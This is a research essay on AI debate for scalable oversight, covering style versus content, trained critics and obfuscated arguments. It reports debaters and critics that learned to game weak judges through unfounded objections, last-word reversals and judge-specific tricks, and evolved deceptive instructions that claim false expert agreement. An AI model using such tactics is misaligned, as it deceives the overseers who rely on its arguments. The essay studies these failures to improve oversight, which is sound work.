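The choice between "killed" and "died" affects an argument's content, because "the water killed three villagers" says what caused the deaths and "three villagers died" doesn't. Choosing between "died" and "passed away" changes only the tone. A rule to use the calmer word could therefore delete the claim in dispute. If designers keep "killed", they should make the debater support the causal claim separately, since a judge can otherwise accept it without any argument. They also can't impose one word on both sides without favouring one of them.

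The selection of facts is also content, because it determines which claims and evidence the judge sees. A misleading selection can consist entirely of true, plain sentences, as in the teacher's letter, and a rewriter told to add nothing cannot correct it. Designers who treat selection as content must either rely on the opponent to supply what is missing or require debaters to disclose evidence against their own side.

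### Content and style in 118 public debates

In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to estimate the effects of content and style together, using transcripts of 118 Oxford-style debates organised by Intelligence Squared U.S. In these debates, panels of experts argue for or against a motion, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains the most votes wins.

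Software divided each debate into about 14 topics, such as the execution of innocent people in a debate on the death penalty. The model then treated each topic as either strong or weak for each side. It also counted linguistic features, including pronouns, emotional words, questions and numbers, and let their effects differ between strong and weak topics. Nobody told the model which topics were strong. It calculated

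score for Pro = max over h of w · [Φ_pro(h) − Φ_con(h)],

where h is a way of labelling the topics strong or weak, Φ adds up a side's features under that labelling, and w holds the weights that the model learned from other debates. It calculated Con's score in the same way, with the two sides reversed, and predicted that the side with the higher score would win.

The model correctly predicted the winner of 87 debates (73.7%), compared with 78 (66.1%) for a standard classifier that used the same linguistic features without topic strength. Always predicting Pro would have been right 60 times. Wang and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant and conclude that the inherent strength of arguments plays a crucial role in who wins.

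The 73.7% accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It is the best result from eight versions of the model, which differed in their starting labels and constraints. The worst version scored 67.8%, getting only two more debates right than the classifier without topic strength. With 118 debates, the 95% interval around 73.7% is also wide, from roughly 66% to 82%.

The more serious problem is that the model never measures content separately from style. In a new debate, it estimates a topic's strength from the same linguistic features that are meant to represent style. It associates strong topics with "we", sadness, disgust and concrete words, and weak ones with "you" and joy. "Strength" may therefore just be a more flexible way of using style to predict votes. The linguistic features also include numbers, names and how many words a side uses to answer its opponent. A faithful paraphraser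 would have to keep much of this.

Wang and colleagues made one independent check. Three people who didn't know the results read the arguments from 20 of the debates, and judged 44.4% of the winners' coherent topics to be strong, compared with 30.1% of the losers'. This suggests the winners had better material. But agreement among the three was low (0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they read the speakers' own words, so style could have affected their ratings too. Giving them neutral rewrites would have helped only if the rewrites kept the content, which is the assumption in question.

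Even a clean measure of argument strength would have shown only what persuades an audience. The policy motions had no agreed answer, so the study can't show whether the stronger arguments were for the right side.

### Removing one feature at a time

Designers can judge each feature of an argument by asking how many wrong verdicts its removal would correct and how many correct verdicts it would make wrong, so they may not need a general rule for separating content from presentation.

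Suppose researchers test two edits separately on 1,000 debates with known answers. Removing bold type corrects 20 verdicts and makes 2 correct ones wrong, while replacing technical terms with everyday words corrects 50 and makes 45 wrong. The researchers should remove the bold type and probably keep the technical terms. They can decide this without settling whether a technical term is content. They would still need to repeat the original debates to see how many verdicts change by chance.

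This requires only a procedure that changes the feature and a fair estimate of the damage, which is much less than requiring sharing, identification and sufficiency for every argument. The estimate will hold only for judges, debaters and subjects similar to those in the test, and it may be too low for harder questions. Features also interact. For example, once a program has removed the headings, bold type may be the only thing that shows a reader where the main claim is.

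Frege would probably not have objected to drawing the line this way. *Der Gedanke* says that which distinctions are essential depends on one's purpose, and that a logician can ignore things that matter to someone interested in beautiful language. A debate designer wants correct verdicts. Keeping "but" may serve that purpose, even though Frege counts it as colouring, because this single word shows the judge where two claims support different conclusions.

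## Persuasion that survives a neutral style

Even perfect neutral rewriting would leave a debater's claims unchanged, including the false ones, and much of the debater's persuasiveness may come from those claims. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews studies in which emotional messages from language models seemed to persuade people less than unemotional, logical ones. A debater trained to win might therefore lose little persuasiveness when a paraphraser removes its emotive language.

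### Critics that learned to attack correct solutions

For example, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on competition mathematics at about the same time as Kenton and colleagues ran theirs. One copy of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed a solution and another copy criticised it. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged whether the solution was correct. The short version of the debate ended with the critique, while the long version added a reply from the proposer and a final turn for the critic. Each turn could run to 768 tokens, several times the 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed their critics.

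Solutions to held-out problems improved during training. With the weak judge, both versions produced more accurate solutions than training the proposer without a critic, though less accurate ones than training it on the true answers. But after about 50 training steps of the long version, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. With a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the decline was slower and milder.

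The critics had learned to condemn every solution. They repeatedly said, in strong language, that it was incomplete or inadequate as a proof. In the long version, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, which left the proposer with nothing to answer, and then to call it incorrect in the final turn.

The solutions improved even as the judge got worse, probably because training compared eight attempts at each problem and favoured those that scored above the average. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later only 20% and 5%. The judge then rejects most correct solutions but still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so training still favours them. However, the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 60 points to 15, and it would vanish if the critic won every time. Something close to that happened to Kenton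 and colleagues before they limited their critic's words.

Kenton and colleagues, whose word-limited critic did much less damage, point out that they used harder problems and more capable models. The tight word limit is another difference, and neither experiment shows which difference mattered most. Wells and colleagues also reported only one run of each kind, and put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the proposer alone.

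### Tone, false claims and the last word

The critiques combined emotive language with a false claim and, in the long version, an attack that nobody could answer. Each of these needs a different remedy. Take an invented critique of a correct and complete solution:

> This proposal is **completely inadequate**. It FAILS to meet the standard of a proof and must be rejected.

A neutral rewrite would be "The solution is not a complete proof." This removes the insult, the capitals and the demand but keeps the false claim, as a faithful paraphrase must.

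Removing the false claim requires somebody to check it. Designers could make checking easier by requiring the critic to name a step and say what is wrong with it, as in "step 4 divides by x, which could be zero". Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can identify an objection as spurious. Someone would still have to decide which objections are spurious, and the weak judge was bad at this.

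Telling the critic to be honest isn't enough to prevent petty objections. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, both groups raised the same petty objections.

The critic's late change of mind works because of the turn order, and it would work in any writing style. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Designers could also adopt the debate tournament rule against new arguments in the last speeches, which would stop a critic from raising its only objection at the end.

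Turn order can matter even without training. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with about 200 words per turn, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. When the debaters took turns, the AI judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six model pairings. The way the debaters got their sides may explain part of this. One model chose its side after reading a description of an imaginary judge, and often picked the side that judge would like over the one it believed. The real judge had no such personality, so the opponent may have been left with the easier side.

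*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that later turns hardly mattered. However, its debaters were not trained to win, so they had no chance to learn tactics such as agreeing at first and attacking at the end.

Wells and colleagues didn't measure how much the tone, the false claims and the turn order each contributed. Researchers could estimate this from finished debates by rewriting the critiques neutrally in one set, deleting the critic's last turn in another, and counting how many correct solutions the judge accepts in each.

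### Tactics that work on one judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared what models learn with and without an opponent. Some versions of Llama 3 8B were trained to debate the science-fiction stories from the reading-comprehension debates, and others to argue about them alone as consultants. The reward was the confidence of a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo, which couldn't read the stories.

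Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while consultancy training had no clear effect on it. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant became repetitive, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Across stages of training, the debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so much of what they had learned seems to have been specific to the training judge.

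A paraphraser could delete the repeated quotations, but it couldn't supply the evidence the consultant left out. Designers could instead have a fresh judge rescore a sample of arguments during training. If a debater does much worse with the fresh judge, it has probably learned tricks that work on the original judge. This check will miss tricks that fool many judges, such as the invented platform policy that deceived both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

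### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument can also mislead, because its flaw is so well hidden that an honest opponent can't find it efficiently, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The opponent has run a fast test which shows that N isn't prime without revealing its factors. The judge doesn't understand the test and trusts only division. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the debater splits the numbers from 2 to √N into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of N.

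Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The opponent would have to factor N to know which one, and we assume that neither debater can do that, so the opponent has to guess. If the guess is right, the debater divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. Getting down to a single number takes about 300 rounds, so the opponent's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

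In the prime-counting debate from the 2018 proposal, Bob could always point to the wrong half because in theory there was no limit on what he could compute. Real debaters can compute only so much, and finding a flaw may take far more work than writing the argument that contains it.

Neutral rewriting can't help here because a claim such as "N has no factor between 10²⁹⁹ and 2 × 10²⁹⁹" is already short, plain and unemotional. A debater can also fit ten such claims into a 150-word turn, and there is no source to check them against.

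### Two protocols against obfuscation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) responded to this problem with prover–estimator debate. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it disputes most, and the debate continues with that claim until it reaches one a person can check.

The estimator never has to find the flaw. In the example, it can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true and still maintain that N isn't prime. If the prover can't factor N either, it can't use those estimates to its advantage.

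Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, summarise what the theory guarantees. On average, a prover gains from honest arguments and loses from dishonest ones, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The argument is stable, so small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't drastically change the conclusion.
- A reasonably short chain of steps leads from the main claim to claims that a person can check.
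- The estimator plays the best possible response to the prover's strategy.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out two weaknesses in the protocol. It fails to keep debaters honest on a small fraction of questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in complicated ways. Their own protocol, from October 2026, fixes both.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers in a field support it. Alice lists the papers that do. If she lists 66 when there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of finding a false one. But if Alice lists only 50, one false entry is enough to reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only 2%. The protocol therefore lets Bob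 object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses immediately if he is right.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each smaller claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Then

ρ = the smallest possible Σ tᵢ such that Σ tᵢ over B ≥ 1 for every set B,

where each B is a set of claims whose answers, if all of them were wrong, would reverse the conclusion. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 on each gives ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, ρ is 50. For the ten ranges in the prime example, where every claim has to be true, ρ is 10.

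Bob picks claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, he picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. He has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't have to know which claims are false. The debate then continues with the claim he picked.

Suppose the rules allow ρ up to 4 and a debate has five levels. One run catches a false answer with probability at least 4⁻⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs are enough to catch it with 99% probability. By comparison, if every claim rests on 99 smaller ones, checking every claim at the lowest level would mean judging 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion.

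Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. They also prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer questions to the human judge unless it uses some knowledge of how the judge arrives at answers.

The proof assumes that an honest Alice can find an argument that stays under the limit and can answer all the smaller claims correctly. A long argument in which every step must hold would exceed the limit, even if every step is right. The proof also treats the person's answer to the last claim as the truth, so it doesn't account for how the claim's wording might change that answer. Neutral wording could still help there, and a single small claim should be fairly easy to paraphrase.

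Guan and Hou tried to train small Llama models in prover–estimator debate, using the same collection of stories as Arnesen and colleagues. Larger models stood in for the person who checks the final claims. Neither side learned much. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and the prover barely changed from its starting point. In a sample debate from a larger model, the smaller claims had little to do with the ones they were supposed to support.

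According to the abstract, the agents exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover's reward stayed mostly negative, so it evidently didn't exploit them for long. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. This seems premature, because they updated the prover only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in the main run, and the models could hardly write a coherent argument to begin with. They also acknowledge that they didn't test obfuscation, so it remains unknown whether the protocol prevents it in practice.

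### Nine exploits and four remedies

The table shows whether each remedy would remove each exploit. "Measured" marks results from AI debates in 2025 and 2026. The other entries are inferences from how the remedy works.

| Exploit | Word limit | Quote check | Neutral rewriting | Score adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | No (measured) | No | Yes | Only features it counts |
| Jargon | Partly | No | Mostly | Only if it measures vocabulary |
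| Length | Yes (measured) | No | Padding only | Mostly |
| Invented evidence | No (measured) | Invented quotations only | No | No |
| Selective true evidence | No | No | No | No |
| Fallacy | No | No | No | No |
| Unfounded objection | Partly (measured) | No | Tone only | No |
| Last word | No (measured) | No | No | Average advantage only |
| Obfuscation | No | No | No | No |

Most of the measured entries come from Kenton and colleagues' critics, which still used emphatic language and invented quotations under a word limit but seldom won with petty objections. The entry for having the last word comes from Carro and colleagues' untrained debaters.

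The entries for quote checks apply to a judge that follows the labels on quotes. Khan and colleagues' AI judge did so only under strict instructions. The "mostly" for length describes the average result, since the adjustment on AlpacaEval worked much better for some models than for others.

Score adjustment can correct for the advantage of speaking last only if the speaking order varies. When the critic always speaks last, as in the mathematics experiments, the regression can't separate that advantage from the critic's skill. Designers would have to let the solver speak last in some debates.

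None of the four remedies removes selective evidence, fallacies or obfuscation. An alert opponent can expose the first two, but obfuscation works against capable opponents too. Training under all four remedies would probably push debaters towards these exploits, because they would be among the few that still worked.

### How much advantage the truth keeps

All of this would matter less if true claims were easier to argue for. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. People answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The adviser had no opponent, so the set-up was closer to consultancy than to debate.

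When an AI adviser disagreed with someone, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% if it was false. These figures pool 677 conversations in which the adviser's track record couldn't explain the difference. The gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were initially 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to persuade.

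The advantage also seems to depend on discussion. When people saw only a message stating the AI's answer, true answers persuaded them no more often than false ones. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that arguing about a claim can expose its weaknesses.

But debate judges usually don't know the answer, and the advantage was negligible for people who were unsure. Confidence wasn't a good guide to accuracy either, as 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The pooled analysis was also exploratory. The AI gave up defending its assigned answer in 12 of the conversations, and without these the overall advantage is just short of statistical significance (p = .053), although the link with confidence gets stronger.

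The last experiment tested the advantage with an analysis planned in advance. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = .060). The gap was smaller for GPT-5 than for humans, but that could easily be due to chance (p = .27), so the results don't establish that the truth matters less when the persuader is more skilled.

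Jones and colleagues also labelled the tactics in each conversation and found that flattery was the one most consistently linked to success. A paraphraser could remove flattery, but it would leave in false statements, which AI advisers made in 94% of the conversations where they defended a false answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* also cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones.

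In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral questions, models won more often when they argued for what they believed. The judge probably shared many of their beliefs, so this may not mean that lying is hard for them. It chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the models believed, it rated those that went against their beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show that arguing for the truth helps a debater.

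## What honest debaters lose under restricted formats

If the truth has only a slight advantage in an argument, a format that makes the truth harder to explain could remove that advantage. An honest debater often has to teach the judge something before the judge can see what is wrong with the opponent's claim. An analogy can explain an unfamiliar subject through one the judge already knows, and a worked explanation can supply missing background. A story puts events in order, and emphasis shows which step matters. Word limits and neutral rewriting can take all of these away, though dishonest debaters lose them too.

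### Analogies and explanations

Most of the evidence on these devices comes from students, not from people judging debates. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 57 experiments on learners who compared analogous cases, such as two ways of solving the same equation. They outperformed learners who studied cases separately or had ordinary lessons by an average of 0.50 standard deviations (95% interval 0.44 to 0.56). This puts the average learner who compared cases ahead of about 69% of the others. But the learners who compared cases had to search for the similarities themselves, which takes more effort than reading an analogy in a debater's argument.

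Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018), in *When Analogies Harm*, studied a situation closer to a judge's. They gave students science texts of about 550 words, some with added analogies, such as a leaking balloon to explain wind. The analogies did not improve comprehension in the first experiment. For the second, they wove the analogies into the explanations and dropped a text whose analogy had not helped. The analogies then improved comprehension by about half a standard deviation. In the first experiment, the analogies added an average of 188 words to each text, which is more than a debater could use in a whole turn under a 150-word limit.

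The analogies also gave some readers a false sense of understanding. Students predicted their test score for each text, and nearly two thirds based their predictions on superficial cues, such as how interesting the text was. When the texts contained analogies, these students tended to do worst on the topics they thought they had understood best.

*Evaluating the effects of analogy enriched text on the learning of science* (2019) reports that readers recalled more and drew fewer invalid inferences when texts included analogies. It concludes that science teachers can use analogies "without reservation". That advice doesn't carry over to debate, where a debater may choose an analogy to mislead.

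Explanations mainly help people who know little about the subject. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Beginners learned more from teaching with a lot of support than with little (d = 0.505), while people who already knew the subject learned more with little support. Support includes more than explanations, but *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) tested explanations specifically, with 93 students learning statistics. It found the same pattern when students had to apply what they had learned, but not when they only had to remember it. A word limit that suits an expert judge may therefore be too tight for a lay judge.

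### Order and emphasis

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model of jury decisions, in which jurors turn the evidence into a story about what happened and why, then choose the verdict that fits it best. They interviewed mock jurors who had watched a filmed murder trial. According to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, 45% of the events the jurors mentioned had not been part of the trial. If a restricted format removes the links between events, judges will probably supply their own.

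In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) tested whether the story affects the verdict. They had 130 students listen to a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for each side. Each side's sentences came either in the order of the events (story order) or in the order in which witnesses had given them at the trial. The table shows how many students chose a guilty verdict:

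| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Putting one side's sentences in story order moved students' verdicts towards that side by 15 to 32 percentage points. Each group had only about 32 students, so the individual differences are imprecise, but the overall effect is large. When both sides used the same order, whichever it was, about 60% of students convicted. A rule that puts both sides' evidence in chronological order should therefore be fairly safe, but a paraphraser that jumbled one side's evidence could harm that side a lot. The experiment measured only which side students favoured, so it can't show whether stories lead to more accurate verdicts.

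There is less evidence on emphasis. In *A Meta-Analysis of Learning Science Concepts from Textual Materials*, Horak (1985) found a positive average effect for reading aids, but that average combines aids that pointed out important information with aids that helped readers connect parts of the text. Alfieri and colleagues cite classroom research in which analogies worked better when teachers pointed out the matching features, such as the equals sign in an equation being like the pivot of a balance. Debaters can still do this in plain words if bold type is removed.

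### A rebuttal cut to claims and sources

Suppose that, in the debate about the village well, the side calling the water safe adds, "Anyone who is worried can simply boil the water." The opponent replies:

> Boiling kills germs but doesn't remove nitrate. Nitrate is dissolved in the water and stays in the pot when the water turns to steam, so it gets more concentrated, just as soup gets saltier the longer it simmers. Suppose a family boils three litres of water with 45 milligrams of nitrate per litre, which is under the limit of 50. The pot holds 135 milligrams. After a litre has boiled away, **the same 135 milligrams** are in two litres, which makes 67.5 milligrams per litre, above the limit.

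A format that allows only claims and their sources might reduce this to:

1. Nitrate is non-volatile. (Chemistry handbook)
2. Boiling three litres down to two raises nitrate from 45 to 67.5 mg/l. (Inferred from 1)
3. The limit is 50 mg/l. (Drinking-water regulations)
4. Boiling does not make the well safe. (Inferred from 2 and 3)

All of this is correct, but a lay judge may not be able to follow it. The judge has probably heard that boiling makes water safe, and the short version leaves out that this advice is about germs. To get from the first claim to the second, the judge must also know what "non-volatile" means and see that the amount of nitrate stays the same while the amount of water falls. If the other side then quotes a health agency's advice to boil doubtful water, software will mark the quote as verified. The judge will then have two sourced claims that seem to conflict, and the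 advice to boil is the more familiar one.

A paraphraser could change "non-volatile" to "does not evaporate". But if the debater had submitted only the short version, a paraphraser told to add nothing couldn't mention germs. The missing point, "Boiling kills germs but doesn't remove nitrate", is only seven words long and probably matters more to the judge than the soup or the bold type does. Designers who want a strict format could reserve a line in each rebuttal for explaining why the opponent's claim sounds right.

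### When the refutation is longer than the lie

An equal word limit can favour the liar. The claim about boiling is 9 words long and the full rebuttal is 101. A limit of 50 words, the tightest that Kenton and colleagues set for their critics, would leave room for the claim but cut the rebuttal in half, a drawback they acknowledge.

Raising the limit for both sides fixes this if the liar makes only a few claims. But suppose that a false claim takes c words, refuting it takes r words, and each side has L words. The liar can make L/c claims and the opponent can refute L/r of them, so the share that the opponent can refute is

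(L/r) / (L/c) = c/r.

This share doesn't depend on L. In the example it is 9/101, or about 9%. With 150 words each, the liar can make 16 such claims and the opponent can fully refute one. With 1,500 words each, the liar can make 166 and the opponent can refute 14.

A limit still protects the honest side from a flood of claims that no judge could sort through. Fully refuting 16 claims like this one would take about 1,600 words, which a patient judge could read, but refuting 166 would take almost 17,000. Flooding may partly explain why critics without a word limit won so often in the mathematics experiment. Unless the rules treat unanswered claims as conceded, an honest debater also doesn't have to answer every claim, because a judge who sees one clearly fail may doubt the rest.

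A cap on the number of claims, like the one in OpenAI's physics debates, deals with flooding more directly. If each turn allows one new claim and 150 words, the full rebuttal about boiling fits. Designers could also give a debater extra words for each new claim the opponent makes, so that flooding the judge would give the other side more room to reply. A liar would get the same allowance for attacking true claims, but an honest debater with one strong argument would give the liar few extra words.

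### Selecting for persuasion

Restrictions do more harm if debaters who try harder to persuade also tend to show the judge more of the truth. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, using the same collection of stories as the reading-comprehension debates. They kept the models' weights fixed and evolved the instructions that told debaters how to argue, starting with 35 instructions in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they dropped half of each family and had a model write new variants of the rest.

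One version of the experiment selected instructions for persuasion, scoring each by how often debaters using it won. The other scored pairs of instructions by how often the judge reached the right answer. Both limited turns to 150 words. Selecting for persuasion gave a smaller gap between accuracy on the training questions and on new ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13.94 percentage points.

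That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from a run with only three training questions. With 100 questions, persuasion led by 0.6 and 3.2 points at two model sizes and trailed by 1.6 points at the third. Instructions selected without the right answers also have little opportunity to overfit to them, so the gap could be small even if very little had been learned.

In one run, the instructions with higher win rates also made the judge more accurate on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. Including a family of instructions deliberately bred to be bad probably raised the correlation, but the result still fits what Khan and colleagues found when they selected persuasive debaters for similar stories.

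Selection also favored deceptive instructions. In one run, rational instructions led for most generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The deceptive instructions that evolved typically told the debater to pose as a leading authority and claim overwhelming expert agreement. Rewriting an argument in a neutral style wouldn't remove a false claim that experts agree.

### Resolving disagreements instead of debating

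*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a method that has no winner. Two models that disagree about a question list the conflicts between their arguments and identify which model has the stronger case on each. Either model can then switch to the other's answer. They continue until they agree, for at most five rounds, and a weaker judge reads their final answers and reasoning.

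In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. In a third condition, both models argued for their answers without seeing each other's arguments. The comparison, from July 2026, used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. These are the averages for two pairs of models and two weak judges:

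| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and answer options only | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed almost nothing to the last result, since it accepted the models' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. Trusting the stronger model in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, although in practice nobody may know which model is stronger. Still, the discussions seem to have helped the models. When the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time, accuracy averaged 59% with disagreement resolution and 42% with debate.

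It is harder to explain why independent arguments beat debate. The rebuttals may have confused the weak judges, or the word limit may have hurt the debaters. The independent advisers were also told to finish with a simple explanation. With GPT-4 as the judge, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution for the one pair of models tested.

One question asked for an intermediate step in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the right answer was 3/7. The model defending the wrong answer said the important step was 3 + 3 = 6. In their simple explanations, both models compared the problem to cooking, with one calling 3/7 a key ingredient and the other calling 6 the seasoning. The analogy was equally easy to use for either answer, but only one side could write out a calculation that reached 24. If designers have to limit the length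 of arguments, this is a reason to favour worked steps over analogies, though it is only one example.

Jiang and colleagues also tried selecting for persuasion by having one model write two or four versions of each message and the other model pick the most persuasive. On one set of 126 questions, the judge was right 85 times without this selection and between 84 and 90 times with it. This may differ from the story debates because persuasive debaters there could show the judge quotations, whereas these judges could check very little. The messages in this test also had to persuade the other model before they reached the judge.

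The comparison assumes that both models honestly follow their instructions. If designers rewarded them for gaining the judge's approval, the models could agree on something false, the kind of collusion that worried Irving and colleagues.

### Gentler designs

Designers could allow analogies, stories and emphasis unless the opponent objects, and have a referee rule on objections as a trial judge does. A debater challenged on the comparison with soup could answer by naming the shared feature, that dissolved material stays behind when water boils away. But opponents would also object to the honest debater's clearest explanations. Researchers do not appear to have tested this design in AI debates.

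Another option is to start with a short limit and give debaters more words when the judge asks for them. This fits the finding that support helps beginners and can hold back experts. In similar debates at New York University, judges could ask questions and accept a small penalty for another round, but the researchers did not compare these with debates of a fixed length. Khan and colleagues found that letting people question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Jiang and colleagues left the judge's questions for future work.

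Letting judges request longer explanations also works only if they notice that they haven't understood something, which people are bad at. Wiley and colleagues report that the correlation between how well readers think they have understood different texts and how well they do on tests is typically about 0.27. In their third experiment, they told some readers to consider whether they could explain the process in the text to a friend, and others to consider qualities such as how easy or familiar the text seemed. The first group judged their understanding more accurately, although the difference was significant on only one of three measures. A debate judge could try to explain the disputed step before declining a longer explanation.

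Designers could also show the judge a neutral version first and the debaters' own version afterwards, and ask for a verdict after each. On questions with known answers, they could check whether the judge switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Researchers do not appear to have tried this in AI debates. The test would need a control group that read the neutral version twice, since a second reading might improve verdicts by itself.

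This design is harder to use in training. If the reward depends only on the first verdict, debaters have no reason to write a helpful full version. If it depends on the second, training rewards rhetoric again, although the judge will have formed a first impression without it.
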